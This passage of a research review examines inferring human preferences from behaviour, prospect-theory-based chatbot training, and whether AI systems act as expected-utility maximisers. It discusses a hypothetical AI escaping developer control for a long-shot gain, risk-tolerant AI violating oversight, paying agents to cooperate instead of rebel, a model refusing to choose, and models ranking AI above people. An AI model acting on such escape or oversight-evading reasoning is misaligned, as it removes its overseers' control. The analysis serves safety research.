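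These are worst cases, and a typical error may be much smaller. The theorems allow for a very wide range of reward functions, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling some out in advance might avoid part of the problem. The scale also doesn't measure how strongly a person cares. Someone who is almost indifferent between two policies chooses nearly at random, so a tiny inaccuracy in the behaviour model can make a slight preference look like its opposite. On this scale that is an enormous error, although the person may lose very little by it. The results are still a good reason not to assume that an almost correct behaviour model gives an almost correct reward function.

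### Goals and mistakes

A system could try to learn the behaviour model from the same observations as the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no system can separate the two from behaviour alone. They describe a person as a reward function combined with a planner, which turns rewards into actions and contains all the person's biases. Any reward function can produce any behaviour when combined with the right planner. For example, someone who always eats apples might like apples and plan well, or hate apples and plan as badly as possible.

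Scientists usually choose between explanations that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are as simple as any:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to act this way.
- The person wants to perform exactly these actions, and does.
- The person wants to avoid exactly these actions, and always does what they want least.

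A program that encodes any of these explanations needs to be hardly longer than one that encodes the behaviour itself. A realistic account of someone's goals and biases would take a longer program. And if we reverse both the goals and the planner in the realistic account, we get an explanation that is about equally simple, in which the person wants the opposite of everything they really want. (These comparisons depend on the programming language, but they should hold for any reasonable one.)

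The common-ratio choices illustrate the problem. For this person, the utility of $3,000 may be more than 80% of the utility of $4,000, in which case taking the 20% chance was a mistake, or less than 80%, in which case taking the sure thing was. Or the person may have made no mistake and have an attitude to risk that expected utility can't represent. All three accounts predict the same choices, so watching the person repeat them won't show which is right.

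Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about people's goals or reasoning that it can't get from observation. They point out that people often agree about when somebody is irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions. This makes the result less worrying for everyday cases, where a program could use the shared assumptions. They help less with the Allais choices, because informed people have disagreed since 1952 about whether those choices are irrational.

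### When irrational behaviour is more revealing

People's biases can make their preferences easier to infer if the system has the right model of those biases. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, such as short-sightedness, optimism and random error, in small artificial environments. They gave an inference program the correct model of each simulated person and measured how much probability it assigned to the person's true reward function. For seven of the eight kinds, some degree of irrationality led to better inferences than perfect rationality did.

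A rational agent may do the same thing whatever its goals. In one environment, the rational agent always walked around a hole to reach a large reward, whether or not there was a small reward nearby. A short-sighted agent went for the small reward whenever there was one, so its path showed whether that reward was among its goals. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and the program inferring the driver's reward function learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, depending on how much it valued speed, and the program learned about half of what there was to learn.

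This finding is compatible with the negative results, because the program had an exact model of how each person deviated from rationality. When Chan and colleagues made it assume Boltzmann rationality instead, its inferences were often worse than its initial guess. Assuming the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often gave better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality.

The one exception was "prospect bias", which comes from Kahneman and Tversky's work and seems the most relevant to the Allais choices. But Chan and colleagues included only its treatment of gains and losses, not probability weighting. Their simulations therefore provide no evidence on whether the Allais pattern would help or hinder a system that modelled it correctly.

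### Building risk attitudes into the model

The earliest of the main remedies lets the system learn a person's attitude to risk along with their goals. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) cites Allais as a reason for giving up expected utility. It assumes that people judge uncertain costs by a coherent risk measure, which is in effect the highest average cost under any of several distorted sets of probabilities. A well-known example is the average of the worst 10% of outcomes. Such measures range from the ordinary average to the worst case alone.

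They tested the method on ten people in a driving simulator, who had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. With one minute of training data per person, the method predicted their driving better than a model that assumed indifference to risk, especially when a collision was possible. This is encouraging for driving, but the sample was small and the experiment did not test for the Allais pattern.

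Whether the method could reproduce that pattern depends on the risk measure. Suppose someone values a lottery by averaging its worst outcomes, up to some share of the probability. They take the certain $3,000 only if the share is below 80%, and the 20% chance of $4,000 only if it is above 95%, so no single share produces both choices. Some other coherent risk measures produce both, including one based on the average of p and p², which worked earlier in Buchak's theory. But a range of measures that starts at ordinary averaging and only gets more cautious can't represent people who overvalue long shots.

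Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, learn a utility function over a person's total reward. Someone might choose a safe €50 over a chance of €150 when they have earned nothing, but take the risk when they have already earned €1,000. Standard methods can't represent this because they assume that a person's choice doesn't depend on past earnings. Lazzati and Metelli prove that many utility functions can fit the same behaviour, and that some of these give wrong predictions in a new environment. Observing the person in several environments reduces the number of utility functions that fit.

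This method is still a form of expected utility, so if someone made one of the common-ratio choices in each of two environments, no utility function would fit both choices. *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues the work on risk.

Another approach is to learn people's biases from data. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Rohin Shah and colleagues with pioneering it in 2019. Shah and colleagues learned the behaviour model and the reward function in separate steps, but this brought very little benefit over assuming Boltzmann rationality. They attributed this to their neural network, which planned less reliably than an exact method. In the review *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bergerson (2021) used Allais's gambles to illustrate where expected utility fails, and found that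 no alternative theory had become the field's main behaviour model.

### Prospect theory as a training objective

Prospect theory has had more influence on how developers train chatbots. Ethayarajh and colleagues' method, KTO, needs only a label of good or bad for each answer, not a comparison between two. Let r be the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give an answer than the old one was, and let z be the average of r over the new model's own answers. Training increases

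- σ(β(r − z)) for good answers
- σ(β(z − r)) for bad answers

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Here z is the reference point that separates gains from losses, and the S-shaped function σ replaces Tversky and Kahneman's power function, which made training unstable. A larger β makes the value level off sooner.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested KTO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. It matched or beat DPO, a popular method that trains directly on pairwise comparisons. Switching from DPO to KTO raised one model's score on a set of school mathematics problems from 40.0 to 53.5. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line lowered the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6 to 6.1.

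These results show that the objective works well, but they are weak evidence that it describes the people who label the answers. The "gains" are changes in a model's probabilities, which the labellers never see. The best settings usually gave good answers at least as much weight as bad ones, whereas in prospect theory losses count for more than twice as much as gains. KTO also leaves out the weighting function, the part of prospect theory that produces the Allais pattern, on the grounds that people don't see the full range of answers a chatbot could give.

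In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) argue that people overestimate how often a model produces extreme outputs, and that training should therefore use a similarly distorted sample of those outputs. They prove that a common safeguard, which limits how much a training step can change the probability of each word, is a special case of this distortion. Their method applies such limits more widely and regularly updates the older model used for comparison.

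With an eight-billion-parameter model, training on fresh answers produced win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high as training on a fixed set. The method eliminated this gap. In mathematics, it let the researchers collect new answers 64 times less often without losing accuracy. However, most of the improvement in the first test came from updating the comparison model, not from the limits that represent probability weighting. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they assume people distort the probabilities of a chatbot's outputs in the same way as those of money prizes.

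### Which preference should the system serve?

Even a model that perfectly predicted someone's choices, such as taking the certain $3,000 today and the 20% chance of $4,000 tomorrow, would not determine what an assistant should choose for that person. The assistant could follow the preference as it stands. This is reasonable if the preference is a considered attitude to risk, as Allais and Buchak believe, and it spares the developers from deciding what a rational person would want.

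An assistant that served whatever preferences best predict behaviour would also copy people's sensitivity to wording. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes expected utility and its risk-weighted extensions, which mainly concern how people should choose, from prospect theory, which predicts how they do. One of its examples is a medical programme described either as saving 200 people or as letting 400 die. Few people would want an assistant to choose differently because of the description. An assistant can therefore use prospect theory to predict a person's choices without using it to choose for them.

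The alternative is to treat some of the choices as errors and infer a corrected utility function, but the assistant must then decide which choices are errors. It will be cautious on the person's behalf if it corrects the choice of the 20% chance, as Savage corrected his own second answer, and will take more risks if it corrects the choice of the sure thing. Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that the choices alone can't determine which correction is right, so the developer would in effect be choosing the person's attitude to risk.

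*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects an assumption behind both options, that an AI system serves someone well by satisfying their preferences as far as possible. It argues that preferences are not basic, either as a description of what people value or as a standard for how to treat them. On this view, an assistant should care why someone wants the sure $3,000. Needing it for rent is a better reason to take it than being unsettled by the word "certain". This seems right, but it makes the assistant's task harder, because reasons are even more difficult to infer from behaviour than preferences.

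The assistant could also ask people what they want. However, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form their preferences partly through such interactions, and that it is unclear which preference should take priority when a quick choice conflicts with a longer-term commitment. A system that aims only to satisfy expressed preferences may succeed by changing what people want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) proposes influencing people's answers on purpose. It argues that even developers with a perfect model of how people choose might want people to answer according to a simpler model that is easier to learn from.

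For the Allais choices, an assistant might show people Savage's table of tickets before asking them to choose. But Savage's and Allais's arguments each changed many people's choices in the Osnabrück experiment, so an assistant that showed only one of the arguments would partly create the preference it then recorded.

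## Can AI systems be modelled as expected-utility maximisers?

Much writing on AI safety assumes that a sufficiently capable AI system will make its own choices as an expected-utility maximiser would. If so, we can predict, without knowing how the system works, that it will trade off the things it wants at consistent rates, weight outcomes in proportion to their probabilities and never show the Allais pattern.

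The usual reason for the assumption is that a trader could exploit any other kind of agent with a money pump. The standard example, from the research group AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, is an agent that prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince and a quince to an apple. The full argument goes like this:

1. An agent that doesn't choose as if it maximised expected utility will, in some situations, give up something it values for nothing.
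2. Developers train AI systems to perform well, and giving things up for nothing is performing badly, so training should remove this behaviour.
3. Advanced AI systems will therefore choose as if they maximised expected utility.

The common claim that an expected-utility maximiser would seek power and resist shutdown needs further premises, because a utility function can just as well favour being switched off.

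Training removes a mistake only if it penalises that mistake, and few training tasks include a trader who offers a carefully designed series of swaps. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) cites work by Chadwick and colleagues, who could still exploit language models in 2025 by building money pumps against the models' preferences and Dutch books (sets of bets that guarantee a loss) against their stated probabilities.

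The conclusion can also be trivially true, because any behaviour fits some utility function if the outcomes are described in enough detail. It predicts behaviour only if the outcomes are limited to things like money or computing power, and then it can be false.

### Preferences with gaps

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the first step. Writers on AI often present this step as a mathematical result, citing theorems that he argues do not establish it.

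| Theorem | What it establishes | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern; Savage | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms are those of an expected-utility maximiser | Does not mention losses or exploitation |
| Dutch book | Someone whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Restricts beliefs, not preferences |
| Complete class | A policy avoids being worse than another in some circumstances and better in none only if it maximises expected utility for some probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

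Money-pump arguments are meant to show that agents that violate the axioms can be exploited, but they rest on assumptions that an AI system might not meet. Thornley concentrates on completeness. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. If it were indifferent, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. If it still has no preference after the dollar is added, it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent its preferences.

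A trader could try to exploit the gap. The agent swaps the egg for the album, since it doesn't prefer the egg, and then swaps the album for the egg minus a dollar, since it doesn't prefer the album to that either. This leaves it a dollar poorer, but it didn't have to make the second swap. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one the agent has already turned down. An agent that follows this policy keeps the album, and no money pump of this kind works on it. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades, the policy never requires it to act against a preference.

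One critic replied that when an agent has no preference between two options, a trader can get it to swap in either direction, because it has no reason to refuse. If so, combining this money pump with the complete class theorem would give a coherence theorem. But an agent with Thornley's policy refuses the trade that would complete the pump. The policy shows that a capable agent could keep incomplete preferences without losing money. It doesn't show that training produces such agents, and nobody has established how common they would be.

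### Where the argument needs independence

An AI system with complete and transitive preferences could still make the Allais choices, so the argument must also rule out violations of independence. According to Thornley, Gustafsson's money pumps for independence assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with incomplete preferences.

An agent without gaps can still escape those pumps by resolute choice, though it will sometimes act against a present preference. This may be a serious objection to a person's rationality, but it is a weaker reason to expect training to remove the behaviour. Developers often reward an AI agent for the result of a whole task. By that measure, a resolute agent with Allais preferences does nothing wrong in the pump, because it never pays for something it could have kept for free.

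A more direct reason to expect training to remove the Allais pattern is that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, normally aims for the highest average reward. If the reward is money, Allais's options B and D have higher averages than their alternatives, so training favours them whether or not anyone tries to exploit the system. Such training pushes the system towards maximising the expected value of whatever its developers reward. Experiments are needed to find out how far this habit extends to other choices.

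### An AI that takes long shots

If an AI system did maximise an unbounded utility function, it would be reckless in the sense explained earlier, because some prize would be large enough to justify any risk. Suppose it values every computer processor equally. It can cooperate with its developers and receive 1,000 processors for certain, or try to escape their control with a one-in-a-billion chance of gaining 10¹⁵. Trying to escape has an expected value of a million processors, so the system tries. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) gives this kind of behaviour as one reason to measure attitudes to risk. An AI that tolerates risk may be willing to violate oversight if the possible gain is large enough.

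The universe contains a limited number of processors, so the system's utility has a ceiling. But the ceiling is so high that the system would treat any gamble it is likely to meet as if there were no ceiling. The ceiling would have to be much lower to stop the system from taking long shots.

Even a low ceiling on utility doesn't make an AI safe. An AI whose utility is 1 if it finishes a job and 0 if it doesn't gains nothing from enormous prizes. But it still prefers a 99.9999% chance of success to a 99.999% chance, and it might take drastic steps to get the higher chance. Its behaviour depends on the options available as well as on the ceiling.

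### Making cooperation the better deal

Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill proposed in 2026 that developers make AI agents averse to risk in the resources they control. An agent with bad goals might then accept payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train language models to have such preferences. Their target was constant absolute risk aversion:

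u(x) = −e^(−αx)

Here x is the agent's money and α determines how cautious it is. Such an agent still maximises expected utility and satisfies independence. Its utility approaches zero as its money grows but never reaches it. Dhoot and colleagues set α at 0.01 per dollar, which makes an even chance of $100 worth about $38 to the agent and the St. Petersburg game worth about $7.

The agent's current wealth doesn't affect its choices, because extra wealth multiplies the utility of every option by the same factor. Developers can therefore reward the right choices without knowing what else the agent owns.

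The table shows why such an agent might be satisfied with little. It compares the most two agents would give up for a chance of $1 trillion, assuming they lose nothing if they fail.

| Chance of success | Agent that values every dollar equally | Agent with α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 billion | $1 |
| 50% | $500 billion | $69 |
| 99% | $990 billion | $461 |

A larger prize would not change the last column. For less than $500, the developers could in principle outbid a rebellion with a 99% chance of success.

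But this function has an upper bound and no lower bound. Utility falls exponentially as losses grow, so the agent would pay about $619 to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of losing $2,000, although the expected loss is a fifth of a cent. The agent gives remote losses the excessive weight that a reckless agent gives remote prizes. Someone might therefore control it as easily by threatening its savings as by paying it.

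Dhoot and colleagues wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character, with lines such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave one to a copy of each model. They then trained the original model to answer as that copy did. In one test question, the model has $70,000 in the bank and can take either an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 or a 78% chance of gaining $890,000. If the gamble it takes fails, it loses everything. The risk-averse agent that the training aims for takes the first gamble, because with losses this large, following its formula amounts to minimising the chance of ruin.

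The method worked better on some of the four Qwen and Gemma models than on others. When the researchers changed the format of the questions, the best-trained versions of the two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on answers to the original questions. On the Gemma models, direct training did as well or better. The larger Gemma model became too cautious on every question designed to check its exact degree of caution, and all four models became more inclined towards immediate rewards. The questions involved hypothetical bank balances, so the results are weak evidence about what an agent would do with a real opportunity to seize resources.

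### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Nobody gave today's language models a utility function, but researchers can try to fit one to their answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a bell curve of utility to each outcome, with mean μ and variance σ². The fitted chance that a model prefers x to y is

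P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. If the means differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Such utilities fitted the choices of larger models better. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one in the fruit example. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models chose more decisively, and took this as a sign of complete preferences. That inference is doubtful, because requiring an answer of "A" or "B" leaves no way to express a preferential gap. A better test would be to improve one option slightly and see whether this affects the choice.

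None of this yet involves risk. The expected-utility property also requires the utility fitted to a lottery to equal the probability-weighted average of the utilities fitted to its outcomes. Andrews summarises the result as showing that larger models behave broadly in line with expected utility, but also cites later stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues that found substantial incoherence.

In this test, broad agreement across many lotteries could hide a failure on the few that produce the Allais pattern. The test also infers the spacing between the fitted utilities from how often a model changes its answer, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived it from choices between lotteries. A mismatch could therefore arise because the assumption about random variation in those answers is wrong, even if the model satisfies independence.

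### Preference or arithmetic?

Tak and colleagues found that reasoning models complied more with the axioms, but this may reflect the models' arithmetic more than their preferences, because the prompts used to test independence instructed them to maximise money. Under that instruction, B is the correct answer to Allais's first question and D to his second, whatever the model would otherwise prefer. Compliance then shows that the model can calculate an expected value and follow instructions, but it is weak evidence of whether the model would take the certain million without that instruction.

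Their other tests did not always set a goal, and reasoning models still tended to maximise expected gains. The probability-weighting and utility curves that the researchers fitted for one small model, Qwen3-4B, were both almost straight. An agent with exactly straight curves can't show the Allais pattern. However, the model strongly preferred bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, which Savage's theory does not allow. When a prompt told it to feel fear, it almost never gambled.

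Language models' apparent caution in the St. Petersburg game can be fragile. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play, accepting only a number as an answer. They tested the models at two settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. At 0.7, 26 models gave finite bids and the median was $10. At zero, 25 did, and the median was $20. Both medians are well above the $1.75 that students typically offered for a game with prizes half as large, but far below the game's infinite expected value.

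The researchers then changed the game. One version stopped after 20 tosses and paid $2²⁰ if no head had come up, so its expected value was $21. The table shows how many models bid at the mathematical limit of each version, including a few answers that were infinite or otherwise impossible.

| Change to the game | Limit | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after 20 tosses | $21, the expected value | 25 | 26 |
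| Player has $10,000 and can play 100 times | $100 per game | 15 | 13 |
| Player has $100 or $10,000 | Everything the player has | 13 | 13 |

Some of the bids in the first row are inconsistent with expected-utility maximisation. The original game always pays at least as much as the shorter one and sometimes more, so no utility function that rises with money could make the shorter game worth more. Yet the median bid for the original game was $10, while nearly every model bid $21 or more for the shorter one. At a temperature of 0.7, at least 11 of the 28 models must have bid more for the worse game.

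A plausible explanation is that the models calculated the answer when it was finite and otherwise gave a figure that sounded sensible, but Huang and colleagues could not identify the cause. They had switched off reasoning mode for most models, so the results mainly concern quick answers. Telling the models to imagine being human made little difference, with 65% of their response patterns staying in the same category at temperature zero.

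### Reasoning models and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 models with 360 people and with an ideal agent that maximises expected payoff. The models fell into two groups, reasoning and conversational. The choices of leading reasoning models, such as GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, correlated at 0.86 to 1 with those of the ideal agent. The correlation was below 0.5 for conversational models and only 0.14 for people. The conversational models did not closely match people either, since no leading model's correlation with human choices exceeded 0.42.

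Ge and colleagues compared related versions of open models and concluded that the main difference was training in mathematical reasoning. This fits the idea that models treat gambles as sums to solve. But all the questions came from three basic pairs of gambles, which the researchers had chosen because people tend to depart from expected payoff in them. When the researchers replaced the stated odds with a list of past results, all the leading models behaved less like the ideal agent, and the conversational ones much less. Real decisions rarely come with stated odds, so the second format may be the better guide to how models would make them.

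Models' choices can also depend on how a problem is worded. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models, now well behind the frontier, choices between options with equal expected values. In a story about a championship game, the models chose the safe tactic 89% of the time when the game was tied and the riskiest tactic 86% of the time when the team was behind. A story about changing careers had the reverse effect, making the models more cautious when they faced losses. When Payne gave two of the models only the numbers, without a story, these framing effects disappeared.

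Newer models seem less sensitive to wording. In November 2026 Mikaelson and colleagues reported that recent models were more consistent than older ones and closer to neutral about risk. In their main test of consistency, a model chose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and a sure amount from 5 to 15. The certainty equivalent was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers count as perfect neutrality. Rewording the question barely affected three of the four leading models they examined most closely.

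The fourth, Claude Opus 5, was more cautious, and its certainty equivalent moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw the sure amounts together or one at a time. Its successor, Opus 5.5, often refused to choose at all. Making models more capable therefore does not automatically make them risk-neutral. Risk neutrality is also not always welcome. GPT-5.6 Sol tended to treat each scenario as a set of numbers, even when the details included legal or moral constraints.

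Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found instead that all 12 models they tested were risk-averse. The models had to pick an investment in a single word, given only each one's average return and how widely its returns varied. They could not write out calculations and had no list of outcomes to average, which may explain the different result. The models ranked investments consistently and rejected plainly inferior ones. But adding an inferior third investment could change how strongly they preferred one of the original two to the other, which should not happen if each investment has a fixed utility. Buchanan and Foster also trained one model to have a chosen degree of risk aversion, which it matched closely.

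### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

If you prefer one gamble to another, it should also have a higher certainty equivalent, meaning that it should be worth more money to you. In the 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often break this rule by choosing a gamble with a high chance of a small prize but putting a higher price on one with a low chance of a large prize.

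A preregistered experiment with 25,920 calls found the same reversal in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. In separate sessions, each model chose between two gambles and named a selling price for each. Choices and prices disagreed 48.4% of the time at the lowest reasoning settings and 30.7% at the highest. Random answers would disagree 50% of the time, so the direction of the disagreements is more informative than the total. At the highest settings, models chose the safer gamble but priced the riskier one higher in 25.4% of cases and did the opposite in 5.3%, an imbalance that random variation would not produce.

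The models rarely gave inconsistent answers when one gamble was better in every respect. The inconsistencies arose mostly when one gamble offered a higher probability of winning and the other a larger prize. Each answer came from a separate session, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would be inconsistent within one conversation. But a business that used one session to choose between projects and another to price them would still face this inconsistency.

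None of these experiments presents a current model with both of Allais's choices without also giving it a goal. Gambles at even odds, like those in the November benchmark's tests, can't reveal the Allais pattern because they don't compare a step from 99% to certainty with a step from 10% to 11%. A direct test would need unfamiliar prizes and probabilities, since models have been trained on many discussions of the original problem and may reproduce the approved answer. Until someone runs such a test, the fact that reasoning models' choices stay close to expected payoff is a good reason to predict B and D when the odds are explicit, but a poor one when the choice is presented as a story.

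### Testing and training for coherence

Models follow expected utility more closely in some settings than in others, so measuring how closely they follow it is more useful than a yes-or-no answer. Helzner proposes a sensitivity score that works like β in the Boltzmann model and separates how reliably an agent follows its goals from what those goals are. In simulations, choices under uncertainty were enough to estimate the score fairly precisely but gave little information about the underlying beliefs and utilities. We could therefore learn that a model maximises some utility function long before we can identify that function.

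Andrews suggests using representation theorems both to test models and to train them. Versions of these theorems for a limited number of choices are especially useful because they identify every restriction the theory places on the answers collected. If a model's answers satisfy all these restrictions, no further test of the same answers could show that they are incoherent. Nobody has to supply correct answers, so a computer can generate as many questions as needed.

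Andrews describes three tests:

- For beliefs, the model states probabilities for related events, and a program looks for the most profitable Dutch book.
- For preferences, the model divides a budget between goods at various prices. The program calculates the same kind of efficiency score that researchers have used for human investors.
- For both together, the model divides a budget between assets that pay out in different circumstances. The program checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function that flattens or stays straight could explain all the answers.

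Suppose a model gives rain a 40% chance and no rain a 50% chance. If these probabilities set the prices of bets, a bettor who stakes half a unit on each outcome pays 0.45 in total and is sure to collect 0.5. The model's penalty is the bettor's sure profit, 0.05 per unit staked. It would be zero if the two probabilities added up to one. Developers could train models to reduce this penalty, as they do other errors. To address the effects of wording, they could also describe the same problem in several ways and penalise the model for answering differently.

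Researchers have already applied the second test to GPT-3.5, whose average efficiency was above 0.997 in simple choices between two goods, higher than people's in similar experiments. Andrews found no example of anyone applying the third test to a language model. That test is also the most controversial training target, because it would penalise a preference for known odds, which some people consider sensible in an AI that faces real uncertainty. The theory behind it also rules out the Allais choices. A developer who trained a model to pass the third test would be taking Savage's side in an unresolved dispute.

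An AI could pass all three tests and still have bad goals. An AI that wanted as few patients as possible to recover could have accurate beliefs, complete and transitive preferences, and no weakness that a trader could exploit. Mazeika and colleagues found that some models' fitted utilities placed AI systems above people. A penalty for incoherence would not change such a ranking, and might make the model act on it more consistently.
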